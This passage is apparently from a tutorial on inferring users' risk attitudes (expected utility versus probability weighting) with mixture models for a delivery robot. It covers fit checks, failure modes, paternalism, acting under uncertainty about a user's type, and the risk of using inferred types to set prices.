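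If the user refused the 28-minute detour as well, the robot would assign almost all of its probability to a cost of 12.7 minutes but only 31% to the linear type. This uncertainty about the type is mostly harmless, because the limits of the two types with this cost differ by about a minute or less at risks of 1%, 10% and 50%.

### If CPT contains EU, why have types?

The main objection to this design is that types are unnecessary because CPT already includes EU as a special case. A learner could give every user a CPT rule with a personal $g$, and the fitted $g$ would be near 1 for linear weighters.

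The objection would be strong if every user answered hundreds of varied questions, but few will. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox simulated people who chose between 100 pairs of lotteries, estimated each person's parameters separately, and predicted their choices between 50 new pairs with a different set of payoffs. Each person's parameters stayed constant, and the fitted model was the one that generated the choices. The true choice probabilities could explain as much as 60–70% of the variation between people in how often they chose the safer lottery, but the estimated probabilities typically explained barely 10%. Counting how often each person had chosen the safer lottery in the first 100 pairs predicted this variation much better. The extra parameter in rank-dependent utility made its estimates worse than those for EU.

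Testing each user separately for EU has a similar weakness, because a weighting user who has given too few informative answers can be labelled EU by default. Monroe (2025), in *The statistical power of individual-level risk preference estimation*, used simulations to test how well two sets of lottery questions classify individuals. The supplement describes one standard method, a likelihood-ratio test that counts a person as an EU maximiser unless a weighting curve fits significantly better. Monroe (2023), in *The Welfare Consequences of Individual-level Risk Preference Estimation*, notes that recent work has found that such classifications lack statistical power. Even for a learner that pools data, unneeded CPT parameters can slow learning about an EU user, as Tung and colleagues suggest.

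These results are evidence against estimating $g$ from each person's data alone, but a personal-$g$ learner can also use data from other users. It can estimate how $g$ is distributed in the population and use that distribution as the prior for each person. The two designs then differ only in the shape they assume for the distribution. The type learner assumes two separate values, while the personal-$g$ learner typically assumes a smooth curve.

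Suppose the population is 27% linear weighters and 73% weighting users with $g = 0.61$, and the collision cost is 100 minutes. A smooth normal distribution with the same mean and spread peaks at about $g = 0.72$, where there are no users. After a linear weighter refuses the 4-minute offer three times, the smooth learner estimates the user's limit at about 2.1 minutes, and the type learner estimates it at 1.1 minutes. The true limit is 1 minute. The type learner's advantage is small, and it shrinks as the answers accumulate.

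It also depends on whether users really fall into clusters. A user with $g = 0.8$ has a limit of 3.4 minutes. With enough varied answers, the smooth learner will find this value, but the type learner can only move between 1 and 7.9 minutes.

Two studies give evidence on whether types fit real people better, though neither makes quite the right comparison. Conte and colleagues fitted rank-dependent utility to everybody, with individual parameters, which is close to the model proposed in the objection. Adding a separate EU type raised the log-likelihood from −6,860 to −6,716 with only four extra parameters, a very large improvement. But the mixture also allowed two levels of noise, and the EU type's errors were about twice as large as the other type's, so some of the improvement could come from modeling noise better.

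Fehr-Duda and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone an individual noise level in both of the models they compared. Their two-type model still raised the log-likelihood from 31,536 to 32,580 with 13 extra parameters. However, the comparison model gave everyone the same preferences, so this result doesn't show that types fit better than individual weighting curves. Testing that would require letting preferences and noise vary by person in both models.

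A second reply, which doesn't depend on sample size, is that no personal $g$ can represent types outside CPT, such as people who follow salience theory. The mixture can include such a type as long as the developer can write down its choice probabilities, and the EM steps stay the same.

### Types with individual variation inside them

The objection is right about one thing: people of the same type differ. A hybrid learner lets them, by giving each type a distribution of parameters:

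$$L_i = \sum_m \mu_m \int \Big[\prod_t P_m(c_{it} \mid C, g, \beta)\Big]\, h_m(C, g, \beta)\; dC\, dg\, d\beta$$

For the linear type, $g$ is always 1. For the weighting type, the learner could use a list of values such as 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The earlier EM steps would then run over combinations of type, cost, $g$ and $\beta$. A new user starts with the population's distribution, which moves close to a personal estimate once the user has answered many questions.

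The types in Conte and colleagues' hybrid overlap, because EU is a special case of rank-dependent utility. In *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, Barseghyan and Molinari (2023) use two types, neither of which is a special case of the other. People of the first type follow EU, with a degree of risk aversion that varies from person to person. People of the second type follow Yaari's dual theory, so they value money linearly but distort probabilities, to a degree that also varies. Barseghyan and Molinari assume nothing about the shape of the distributions of risk aversion and probability distortion. They prove that one can recover both distributions and the share of each type from the data if prices vary enough between two lines of insurance. They also assume that each household has the same preferences in both lines.

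For the robot, keeping the weighting type's values of $g$ well below 1 separates the types in the same way. A hybrid with only these two types is then a CPT model in which an unusual number of users may have $g = 1$ exactly. We can describe this model equally well without the word "type", provided that the distribution of $g$ can have a spike at $g = 1$. We have to determine from the data whether the spike exists.

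### Checking the fit

The first check uses simulated users whose types and costs the developer knows. Each simulated user should answer the same offers as a real user, the same number of times, and the developer then fits the model to the simulated answers. If every cost is again 100 minutes, the robot knows this, and each user answers the 4-minute offer three times, the learner should classify about 91% of linear weighters and 96% of weighting users correctly. If it does much worse, there is probably a bug.

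The same check can expose a bad set of questions. With the three possible costs from the table above, the probability of the linear type never rises above 45% after three answers at a 1% risk. The learner would therefore label every user a weighting user and misclassify all the linear weighters.

Simulating only users who fit the model makes the check too easy to pass. The developer should also simulate users whose $g$ falls between the types, users who ignore small risks, and users who answer carelessly. Another simulated population should have no types, with $g$ varying smoothly from person to person. If the procedure reports two distinct groups in that population too, then finding two groups among real users is little evidence that they fall into types.

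The second check is how well the model predicts held-out choices. The developer should hold out whole risk levels, for example by fitting the model to choices at 1%, 10% and 50% and testing it at 5% and 80%, because even the wrong risk model can predict well at the risk levels it was fitted to. The developer should also hold out some users entirely. For each of them, the learner updates the type probabilities using the first few answers, then predicts the user's remaining answers.

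These predictions should be compared with those of alternative models that let the collision cost and the noise vary just as freely between users, so that the models differ only in how they treat risk.

| Rival learner | What it assumes about risk | If it predicts as well as the type learner |
|---|---|---|
| Single EU | Everyone weights probabilities linearly | Differences in values and noise may explain the choices |
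| Single CPT | Everyone has the same $g$ | Users may distort probabilities alike |
| Individual CPT | Each user has a personal $g$ | Distinct types may add nothing |

The developer should make these comparisons separately for users with 3, 10 and 30 answers. If types help mainly by reducing the data needed from each user, their lead over individual CPT should be largest for users with the fewest answers. The comparisons should also include the simple count that did well in Wilcox's simulations, which for the robot is the share of detours the user has accepted so far.

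A poor score doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Wilcox grouped predictions into bands five percentage points wide and compared each band with the share of people who made the predicted choice. Even when the model was true, 100 choices per person were too few for good agreement. A developer can simulate users from the fitted model and run the same test on them. If the model scores about as badly on real users as on simulated ones, the developer needs more answers per user. If it scores much worse on real users, it is missing something about how people choose.

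Standard statistics can support different numbers of types. In the Beijing data, AIC and BIC, two common criteria that balance fit against the number of parameters, favoured three types over two. A criterion based on entropy, which favours models that assign people clearly to types, supported two. The third type came from splitting the majority into two similar groups, while the near-linear minority kept its size and members. Fehr-Duda and colleagues kept two types because the third added little. A robot developer could decide by checking whether the extra type improves predictions at new risk levels.

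### How the fit can fail

Some mixture models find groups that differ only in how noisy their choices are. *Users as Annotators* (2025) does this intentionally, using EM to infer how attentive each user is, and one version has casual and attentive users as its two types. But this is a failure when the goal is to find risk types. Two warning signs are types with similar curves but very different sensitivities, and an advantage over the single-type model that disappears when the types must have the same distribution of $\beta$.

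Offers well above and well below a user's limit help distinguish noise from weighting. For example, suppose a careless linear weighter has $\beta = 0.05$ and a weighting user has $\beta = 0.5$, and both consider a collision as bad as losing 100 minutes.

| Detour to avoid a 1% risk | Careless linear weighter accepts | Weighting user accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 49% | 95% |
| 4 min | 46% | 88% |
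| 12 min | 37% | 11% |

The careless user accepts far more of the longest detours, which no user in this example considers worthwhile.

Real types can differ in noise as well as in their decision rule. In *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), the group whose beliefs came closest to Bayes' rule also made much noisier decisions than another group whose beliefs barely responded to the evidence. Two ways of fitting types in that study gave seemingly different estimates of how many people held each kind of belief, but implied quite similar decision thresholds. So it helps to compare what the types would do before comparing their labels or sizes.

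*Measuring and Comparing Two Kinds of Rationalizable Opportunity Cost in Mixture Models* judges whether a difference between types matters by comparing the loss from following the wrong type's preferences with the loss from choosing noisily. If noise causes the larger loss, the types have similar implications for people's welfare. If the weighting user above took the direct route, as a linear weighter would, instead of the 4-minute detour, they would lose the equivalent of 3.9 minutes. The user's own noise causes that mistake only 12% of the time, for an average loss of about half a minute per offer, so the difference between these two types is large enough to matter.

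Types can also reflect the topic of a request instead of the person making it. This is likely if the mixing weights depend on the request, as they do in the mixture by Shen and colleagues. For a robot that delivers both parcels and medicine, an inferred "cautious type" might only represent medicine deliveries. The developer can check by computing each user's posterior over types separately for each kind of delivery. If the same users keep changing type between kinds of delivery, the types describe deliveries.

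Such changes may occur because users consider a collision worse when the robot carries medicine. If so, letting the collision penalty differ between medicine and parcels should make their types stable again. Users may instead apply different decision rules to the two kinds of delivery. *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences* (2023), a comment on Barseghyan and Molinari's model, adds a group of people whose rule depends on the context. If 20% of users always weight probabilities linearly, 60% never do, and 20% do so only for parcels, then 40% weight them linearly for parcels and 20% for medicine.

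EM can also stop at a poor local optimum. The usual sign is that different starting values lead to different likelihoods, and the developer should keep the fit with the highest one. If two types start with identical parameters and share the same choice rule, EM can never separate them, because every update gives both the same new parameters. If fits with different parameters reach the same likelihood, more starting values won't help. The developer needs different questions, because the current ones can't distinguish between those parameters, and as Kops and colleagues point out, consistent estimation is then impossible.

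Overconfident posteriors are the hardest failure to notice because a clear classification looks like success. In the Beijing data, entropy was extremely low with both two and three types, so clear assignments don't establish that the number of types is right.

Repeated questions can make the learner overconfident. If the user in the worked example remembers the first refusal and repeats it, the second and third refusals add no information, and the probability of the linear type should stay at 71% instead of rising to 99%. Ignoring carelessness has a similar effect. If $\beta$ is really 0.1 for both types, three independent refusals justify a probability of only 52%.

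Users may also overlook some offers. Barseghyan and Molinari allow for households that consider only some of the available insurance options. If the robot's users miss one offer in five at random and the robot takes the direct route by default, the probability of the linear type is only 51% after the first apparent refusal and 90% after three.

A high probability for one type can be most misleading when the user belongs to neither. The user with $g = 0.8$ refuses the 4-minute offer 58% of the time, so 12 refusals and 8 acceptances would be typical of 20 independent answers. These answers raise the probability of the linear type from 27% to more than 99.9%, although the user's limit is 3.4 minutes, not 1. The poor fit can be detected from the same answers, because a linear weighter would accept eight or more of the 20 offers only about 2% of the time, and a weighting user would almost never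 refuse as many as 12.

The developer can run this test for every user by estimating how often the most probable type would produce a record as unusual as the user's actual record. If many users fail, the model needs more variation within types or an additional type.

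## Deciding for a user whose risk type has been inferred

A good model of a weighting user predicts that they will accept a 5-minute detour to avoid a 1% risk of collision. That doesn't settle whether the robot should take the detour when it picks the route itself, because the user's choice could be a mistake even if the model predicts it correctly.

### Predicting a partner

A robot that works beside someone mainly needs to know what that person will do next. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a CPT model of their human partner and compared it with the usual noisily rational model, which ranks options by expected reward.

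The researchers first surveyed 30 people online about approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. They varied the chance that the light would turn red (5% or 95%), how much people knew about that chance, and whether they had to answer within eight seconds. Most people chose to stop in all conditions, even when the chance was 5% and accelerating had the higher expected reward. The two models fitted equally well at 95%, but CPT fitted much better at 5%.

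In the next task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower never fell and earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, averaging 21 points. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower, and CPT again fitted much better.

Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm that was meant to avoid getting in their way. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the arm used the noisily rational model, it often reached for a cup its partner wanted. When it used the CPT model, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. People also slightly preferred working with the arm when it used the CPT model, though this difference was not quite significant.

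A robot does better when it expects caution from cautious people, but this is weak evidence for probability weighting. The noisily rational model was a weak baseline for CPT because it can never predict that most people will choose the option with the lower expected reward. Kwon and colleagues also scored both models on the choices they had used to fit them. An EU model with a curved utility function could also have predicted that people would choose the stable tower. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, CPT predicts the unstable tower instead, because it raises the weight on that tower's 20% chance of success to 26%.

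Later work has not settled which model a robot should use. In the pilot study by Lin and colleagues, logistic regression fitted people's choices about as well as CPT did. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) gave 271 students 100 lottery choices each. They classified almost all of the students as following EU or rank-dependent utility, with a majority following rank-dependent utility. Most students treated a loss as a reduction in the money they had just received, so a robot shouldn't assume CPT's reference point.

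Kwon and colleagues fitted one model to everybody's choices, so their robot made the same predictions for every partner. Inferring types could improve its predictions for the people who built the unstable tower. But the person decided which tower to build, so a better forecast would still only help the arm choose which cup to leave alone. A delivery robot, however, often has to make such decisions itself.

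### One delivery, two answers

The weighting user considers a collision as bad as 100 minutes of delay and has $g = 0.61$. The table shows how bad each route is, in minutes of certain delay, under two standards.

| | Judged by the user's own choices | Judged by stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, 1% collision risk | 7.9 min | 1 min |
| 5-minute detour | 5 min | 5 min |

The robot could take the detour, because the user would. It could keep the user's penalty for a collision but weight it by the stated 1% risk, and drive straight ahead. Or it could show the user the conflict and ask.

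The two standards give different answers only for some detours. At a 1% risk, they differ for detours between 1 and 7.9 minutes. Under both, the robot should take a shorter detour and refuse a longer one. At a 50% risk, they differ only between 45 and 50 minutes. Outside these ranges, the robot can choose without settling whether probability weighting is a mistake.

### Is probability weighting a mistake?

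The case for correcting it is clearest when deliveries repeat. Over 100 deliveries at a 1% risk, the direct route causes one collision on average, for a loss of 100 minutes, while the detours add 500 minutes.

The weighting user would agree if they had to choose one rule for all 100 deliveries. Suppose collisions are independent and the user applies the same curve to the total number of collisions. Always driving straight ahead is then as bad as

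$$100 \sum_{k \ge 1} w\big(P(\text{at least } k \text{ collisions})\big) \approx 125 \text{ minutes}$$

of certain delay, which is far better than 500. The same person, with the same $g$, prefers the detour on each delivery and the direct route as a policy. A robot that promises to do what its user would choose still has to decide which of these choices it means.

Measured weighting also depends on how the odds are presented. In the experiment by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, the fitted parameter was closer to 1 when people saw lists of past outcomes instead of percentages. A considered attitude to risk probably wouldn't change with the display.

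However, before correcting a user, the robot must establish whether their limit reflects how they handle probabilities or how much they mind collisions. A linear weighter who considers a collision as bad as a 790-minute delay has the same 7.9-minute limit at a 1% risk as the weighting user. If the robot misclassifies this person as a weighting user, its correction overrides how much they mind collisions, although they made no error in handling probabilities. A robot that follows the 7.9-minute limit at a 1% risk treats both people correctly by their own standards. The user may also have good reason to doubt the robot's estimate that the risk is 1%.

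*Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) distinguishes between judging a person mistaken by a standard within their own point of view and by one outside it. Even when a correction uses the user's own collision cost, it also relies on linear weighting, which is an internal standard only if the user accepts it, for example after seeing the totals for 100 deliveries.

The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that rational people have to accept it. In her risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble's value starts from its worst outcome and adds the improvement offered by each better outcome, multiplied by a function $r$ of the chance of doing at least that well. For the direct route, this gives

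$$-100 + r(0.99) \times 100$$

which is $-7.9$ if $r(0.99) = 0.921$. The number is the same as under CPT, but the interpretation differs. The user fully believes that the risk is 1%. They give the worst outcome extra weight because they care about how good and bad outcomes are spread over the possibilities, as well as about the average. On this view, replacing $w(p)$ with $p$ would be like replacing the user's collision cost with the robot's own.

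This attitude can make a user abandon their own plan. Suppose the short route has a 10% chance of a collision, and the long route has a 30% chance of a 45-minute delay. There is a 70% chance that a bridge is open, in which case both routes are certain to arrive on time. These are the odds in the second query of the Allais pair, where the weighting user prefers the long route. The robot sets out and learns that the bridge is closed. The long route now means a certain 45-minute delay, while the short one has a one-in-three chance of a collision, a risk this user considers as bad as a certain 34.7-minute delay. The user now prefers the short route, even though the original odds already included the chance of a closed bridge. An EU user would never switch like this. A defender of Buchak's view can answer that the robot should stick to the original plan, but it would then be acting against the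 user's current preference.

The curve in the example is also harder to defend than caution in general. This user gives extra weight to a 1% risk and too little to a 50% risk, and a concern for the worst outcome explains only the extra weight.

Another argument for following the user is that the delivery and the time are theirs, so the decision belongs to them. This argument doesn't depend on whether weighting is rational. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* describes a similar view among people who favour nudges, interventions that steer a choice without removing options. They think someone who rejects a nudge may well have good reasons.

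A robot that acts on an inferred risk type is predicting a decision the user has not made, perhaps from a curve estimated mostly from other people's choices. Respect for people's decisions is a strong reason to follow their instructions, but a weaker reason to act on a prediction of what they would choose. It also doesn't extend to risks to other people. If a collision could injure a pedestrian, the robot needs a safety limit that no user's risk type can relax.

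### Judging a choice by the person's own model

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether insurance benefits the people who buy it. Harrison and Ng (2016), in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, argue that a purchase alone doesn't prove a benefit, because if it did, buying insurance could never be a mistake.

Researchers asked 111 students at Georgia State University to make 80 choices between lotteries and classified each student as following expected utility or one of three versions of rank-dependent utility. Each student then made 24 decisions about whether to insure part of a $20 endowment, at premiums from 20 cents to $4.80. For each decision, the researchers used the student's own fitted model to calculate the guaranteed amount of money that would be worth as much to the student as each option. The benefit of the decision is the amount for the chosen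 option minus the amount for the rejected one, so it is negative when the student chose the option their own model values less.

The average benefit was $0.28 per decision, but students also gave up a large amount by buying insurance when they shouldn't have or not buying it when they should have. Harrison and Ng conclude that the share of people who buy insurance can be a misleading measure of whether it helps them.

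Harrison and Ng's standard keeps each person's probability weighting and corrects only choices that don't fit it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weighting user would refuse the 5-minute detour about 19% of the time. Those refusals are mistakes under this standard, but they are the user's only correct choices if the detour is judged by the stated probabilities.

The method assumes that people's lottery choices reveal the risk attitude that should govern their insurance choices. In *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures*, Harrison and Ross (2017) argue that anyone who wants to allow for mistakes must make an assumption of this kind. They had a practical reason to consider it, because a South African investment company had hired them after many of its customers bought sensible funds and then sold them, or traded too much, when prices fell. The company wanted to know whether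 an interactive explanation of the funds' histories would help.

In the experiment, 193 university employees each made 50 lottery choices, then invested in simulated funds with or without the explanation. Harrison and Ross counted a person as following EU unless a statistical test found probability weighting. The share counted as EU was 50% at a 10% significance level, 57% at 5%, and 67% at 1%, so the type assigned to about one person in six depended on the threshold. If the company had corrected only the people labelled as weighters, a conventional choice of significance level would have determined who they were.

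Under a popular rule for such cases, teaching people better ways to decide is acceptable, but changing their surroundings to steer them needs special justification. Harrison and Ross found that this distinction did not hold in their project, and concluded that such decisions need case-by-case ethical judgement.

### What a wrong label costs

Monroe (2018), in *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, tested Harrison and Ng's classification on simulated people whose types he knew. The table shows his results for a population with parameters based on Harrison and Ng's data. Each dollar figure is how much the method underestimated a person's total benefit from the 24 insurance decisions. The true benefit averaged about $15 for EU people and $28 for weighters.

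| | EU people | Weighters |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 88% | 38% |
| Error if the label is right | $0.52 | $4.40 |
| Error if the label is wrong | $4.50 | $10.09 |
| Average error with classification | $0.99 | $7.91 |
| Average error with the weighting model for nearly everyone | $1.61 | $5.30 |

Classification missed most of the weighters, and the estimates for weighters also had larger errors. Monroe therefore tried fitting the weighting model to everyone and using EU only when that fit failed. This made the estimates $2.60 more accurate for weighters and $0.62 less accurate for EU people. On average, this policy is better than classifying people first unless more than about 81% of them follow EU, a far higher share than the mixture studies of students found.

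Asking more questions also improves accuracy, but slowly. The method classified 75% of weighters correctly with 400 choices per person instead of 80, and 93% with 1,040.

These dollar amounts measure errors in the researcher's estimate, not money that anyone lost. Unlike the robot's weighters, the simulated ones neglect rare losses instead of exaggerating them. Their curve gives a 10% chance of a loss a weight of only about 2%. The amounts carry over less well than the general lesson, which is that a model that includes EU as a special case can describe an EU person fairly well, but EU cannot describe a strong weighter.

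In *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020) dropped the labels and reanalysed Harrison and Ng's data with a model that estimates everyone's parameters together. The estimates for people with uninformative answers therefore also draw on other people's answers. The original method had produced no usable estimates for 9 of the 111 students, and none from the most general model for another 22. The joint model produced estimates for all 111.

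Gao and colleagues also tested how well they could evaluate insurance decisions with fewer questions. They calculated the share of the available benefit that each student had obtained from those decisions. Results from a random 20 of each student's 80 lottery choices had a correlation of 0.79 with those from the full data, and results from 40 choices had a correlation of 0.90. The weighting parameters were harder to recover, so a learner may be able to evaluate a person's decisions reasonably well before it can describe their weighting curve precisely.

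### Acting before the type is certain

Gao and colleagues point out that the benefit calculated from a person's average parameters can differ from the average benefit over all their plausible parameters. The same is true of types. If $\tau_m$ is the posterior probability of type $m$ and $V_m(a)$ is the value of route $a$ to that type, a robot that averages over types picks the route with the highest

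$$\sum_m \tau_m V_m(a)$$

A robot that assigns the user to the likeliest type looks at only one term of this sum.

Suppose the robot follows its users' own valuations. After Ana's first refusal, it assigned a 62% probability to her being a linear weighter. It must now choose between a 3-minute detour and a direct route with a 1% risk. The table shows how much worse each route is than the best one for her type.

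| | If Ana is a linear weighter (62%) | If Ana is a weighting user (38%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 2 min | 0 min | 1.2 min |
| Direct route | 0 min | 4.9 min | 1.9 min |

The robot takes the direct route if it assigns Ana to the more likely type. If it averages over both types, it takes the detour, because wrongly exposing a weighting user to the risk is more than twice as bad as wrongly delaying a linear weighter. The direct route is better only if the probability that Ana is a linear weighter exceeds 71%.

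The sum makes sense because both types' losses are in minutes of guaranteed delay. If each type's utility has its own units, as in Lausanne, the developer first has to convert the values into a common unit. Harrison and Ng used guaranteed amounts of money for this.

Averaging over types also matters for a robot that uses stated probabilities, because its estimate of the collision cost depends on the user's type. Suppose a user would accept a detour of up to 7.9 minutes to avoid a 1% risk of collision. The robot assigns an 80% probability to a weighting user with a collision cost of 100 minutes and 20% to a linear weighter with a collision cost of 790 minutes. At the stated 1% risk, the direct route's expected collision cost is 1 minute for the more likely type and 2.4 minutes averaged over both. The robot should therefore accept a 2-minute detour, although it would reject that detour if it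 considered only the more likely type.

### Asking, consent and exploitation

A question is worth asking if it saves the user more time than it takes. A perfectly informative answer from Ana would save an average of 1.2 minutes on one delivery, so it is hardly worth interrupting her for a single parcel. If she has 100 similar deliveries ahead, the same answer could save about two hours, so the robot should ask her once for a rule and let her change it later.

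People seem to prefer helping others by informing them rather than by restricting their choices. The Norwegian School of Economics' *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic preferences* describes an experiment in which participants could intervene in someone else's risky choice. Over 85% provided information, while only about a third removed the risky option.

The wording of the question can still bias the answer. "A 1% risk of collision on this trip" encourages the user to give weight to a rare event, while "one collision in 100 trips, or 500 minutes of detours" encourages them to add up the outcomes over many trips. The robot should show the user both wordings. If the user still wants the detours after seeing the totals, there is much less reason to call their preference an error.

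An inferred type is also commercially valuable. A delivery company could charge the weighting user up to the value of 7.9 minutes of their time for a guaranteed collision-free route, although the risk it removes would take 1 minute of their time on average. If the company believed in following its users' preferences, it could describe this as good service.

Harrison and Ross describe a similar conflict of interest in the investment industry. A company earns more commission from customers who trade too much, but it also loses business when disappointed customers withdraw their money. Harrison and Ross had no access to their client's accounts and couldn't say how far self-interest motivated the client's wish to help. Their study shows why good intentions are a poor safeguard, though it doesn't show that any company exploited customers' risk types.

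A user who agrees to personalized routes has not agreed to personalized prices. The developer should tell users that the robot infers how they treat risk, let them see and override their inferred risk type, and keep that type out of the systems that set prices and choose which extras to offer. An auditor could then compare what users of different inferred types pay for the same delivery.
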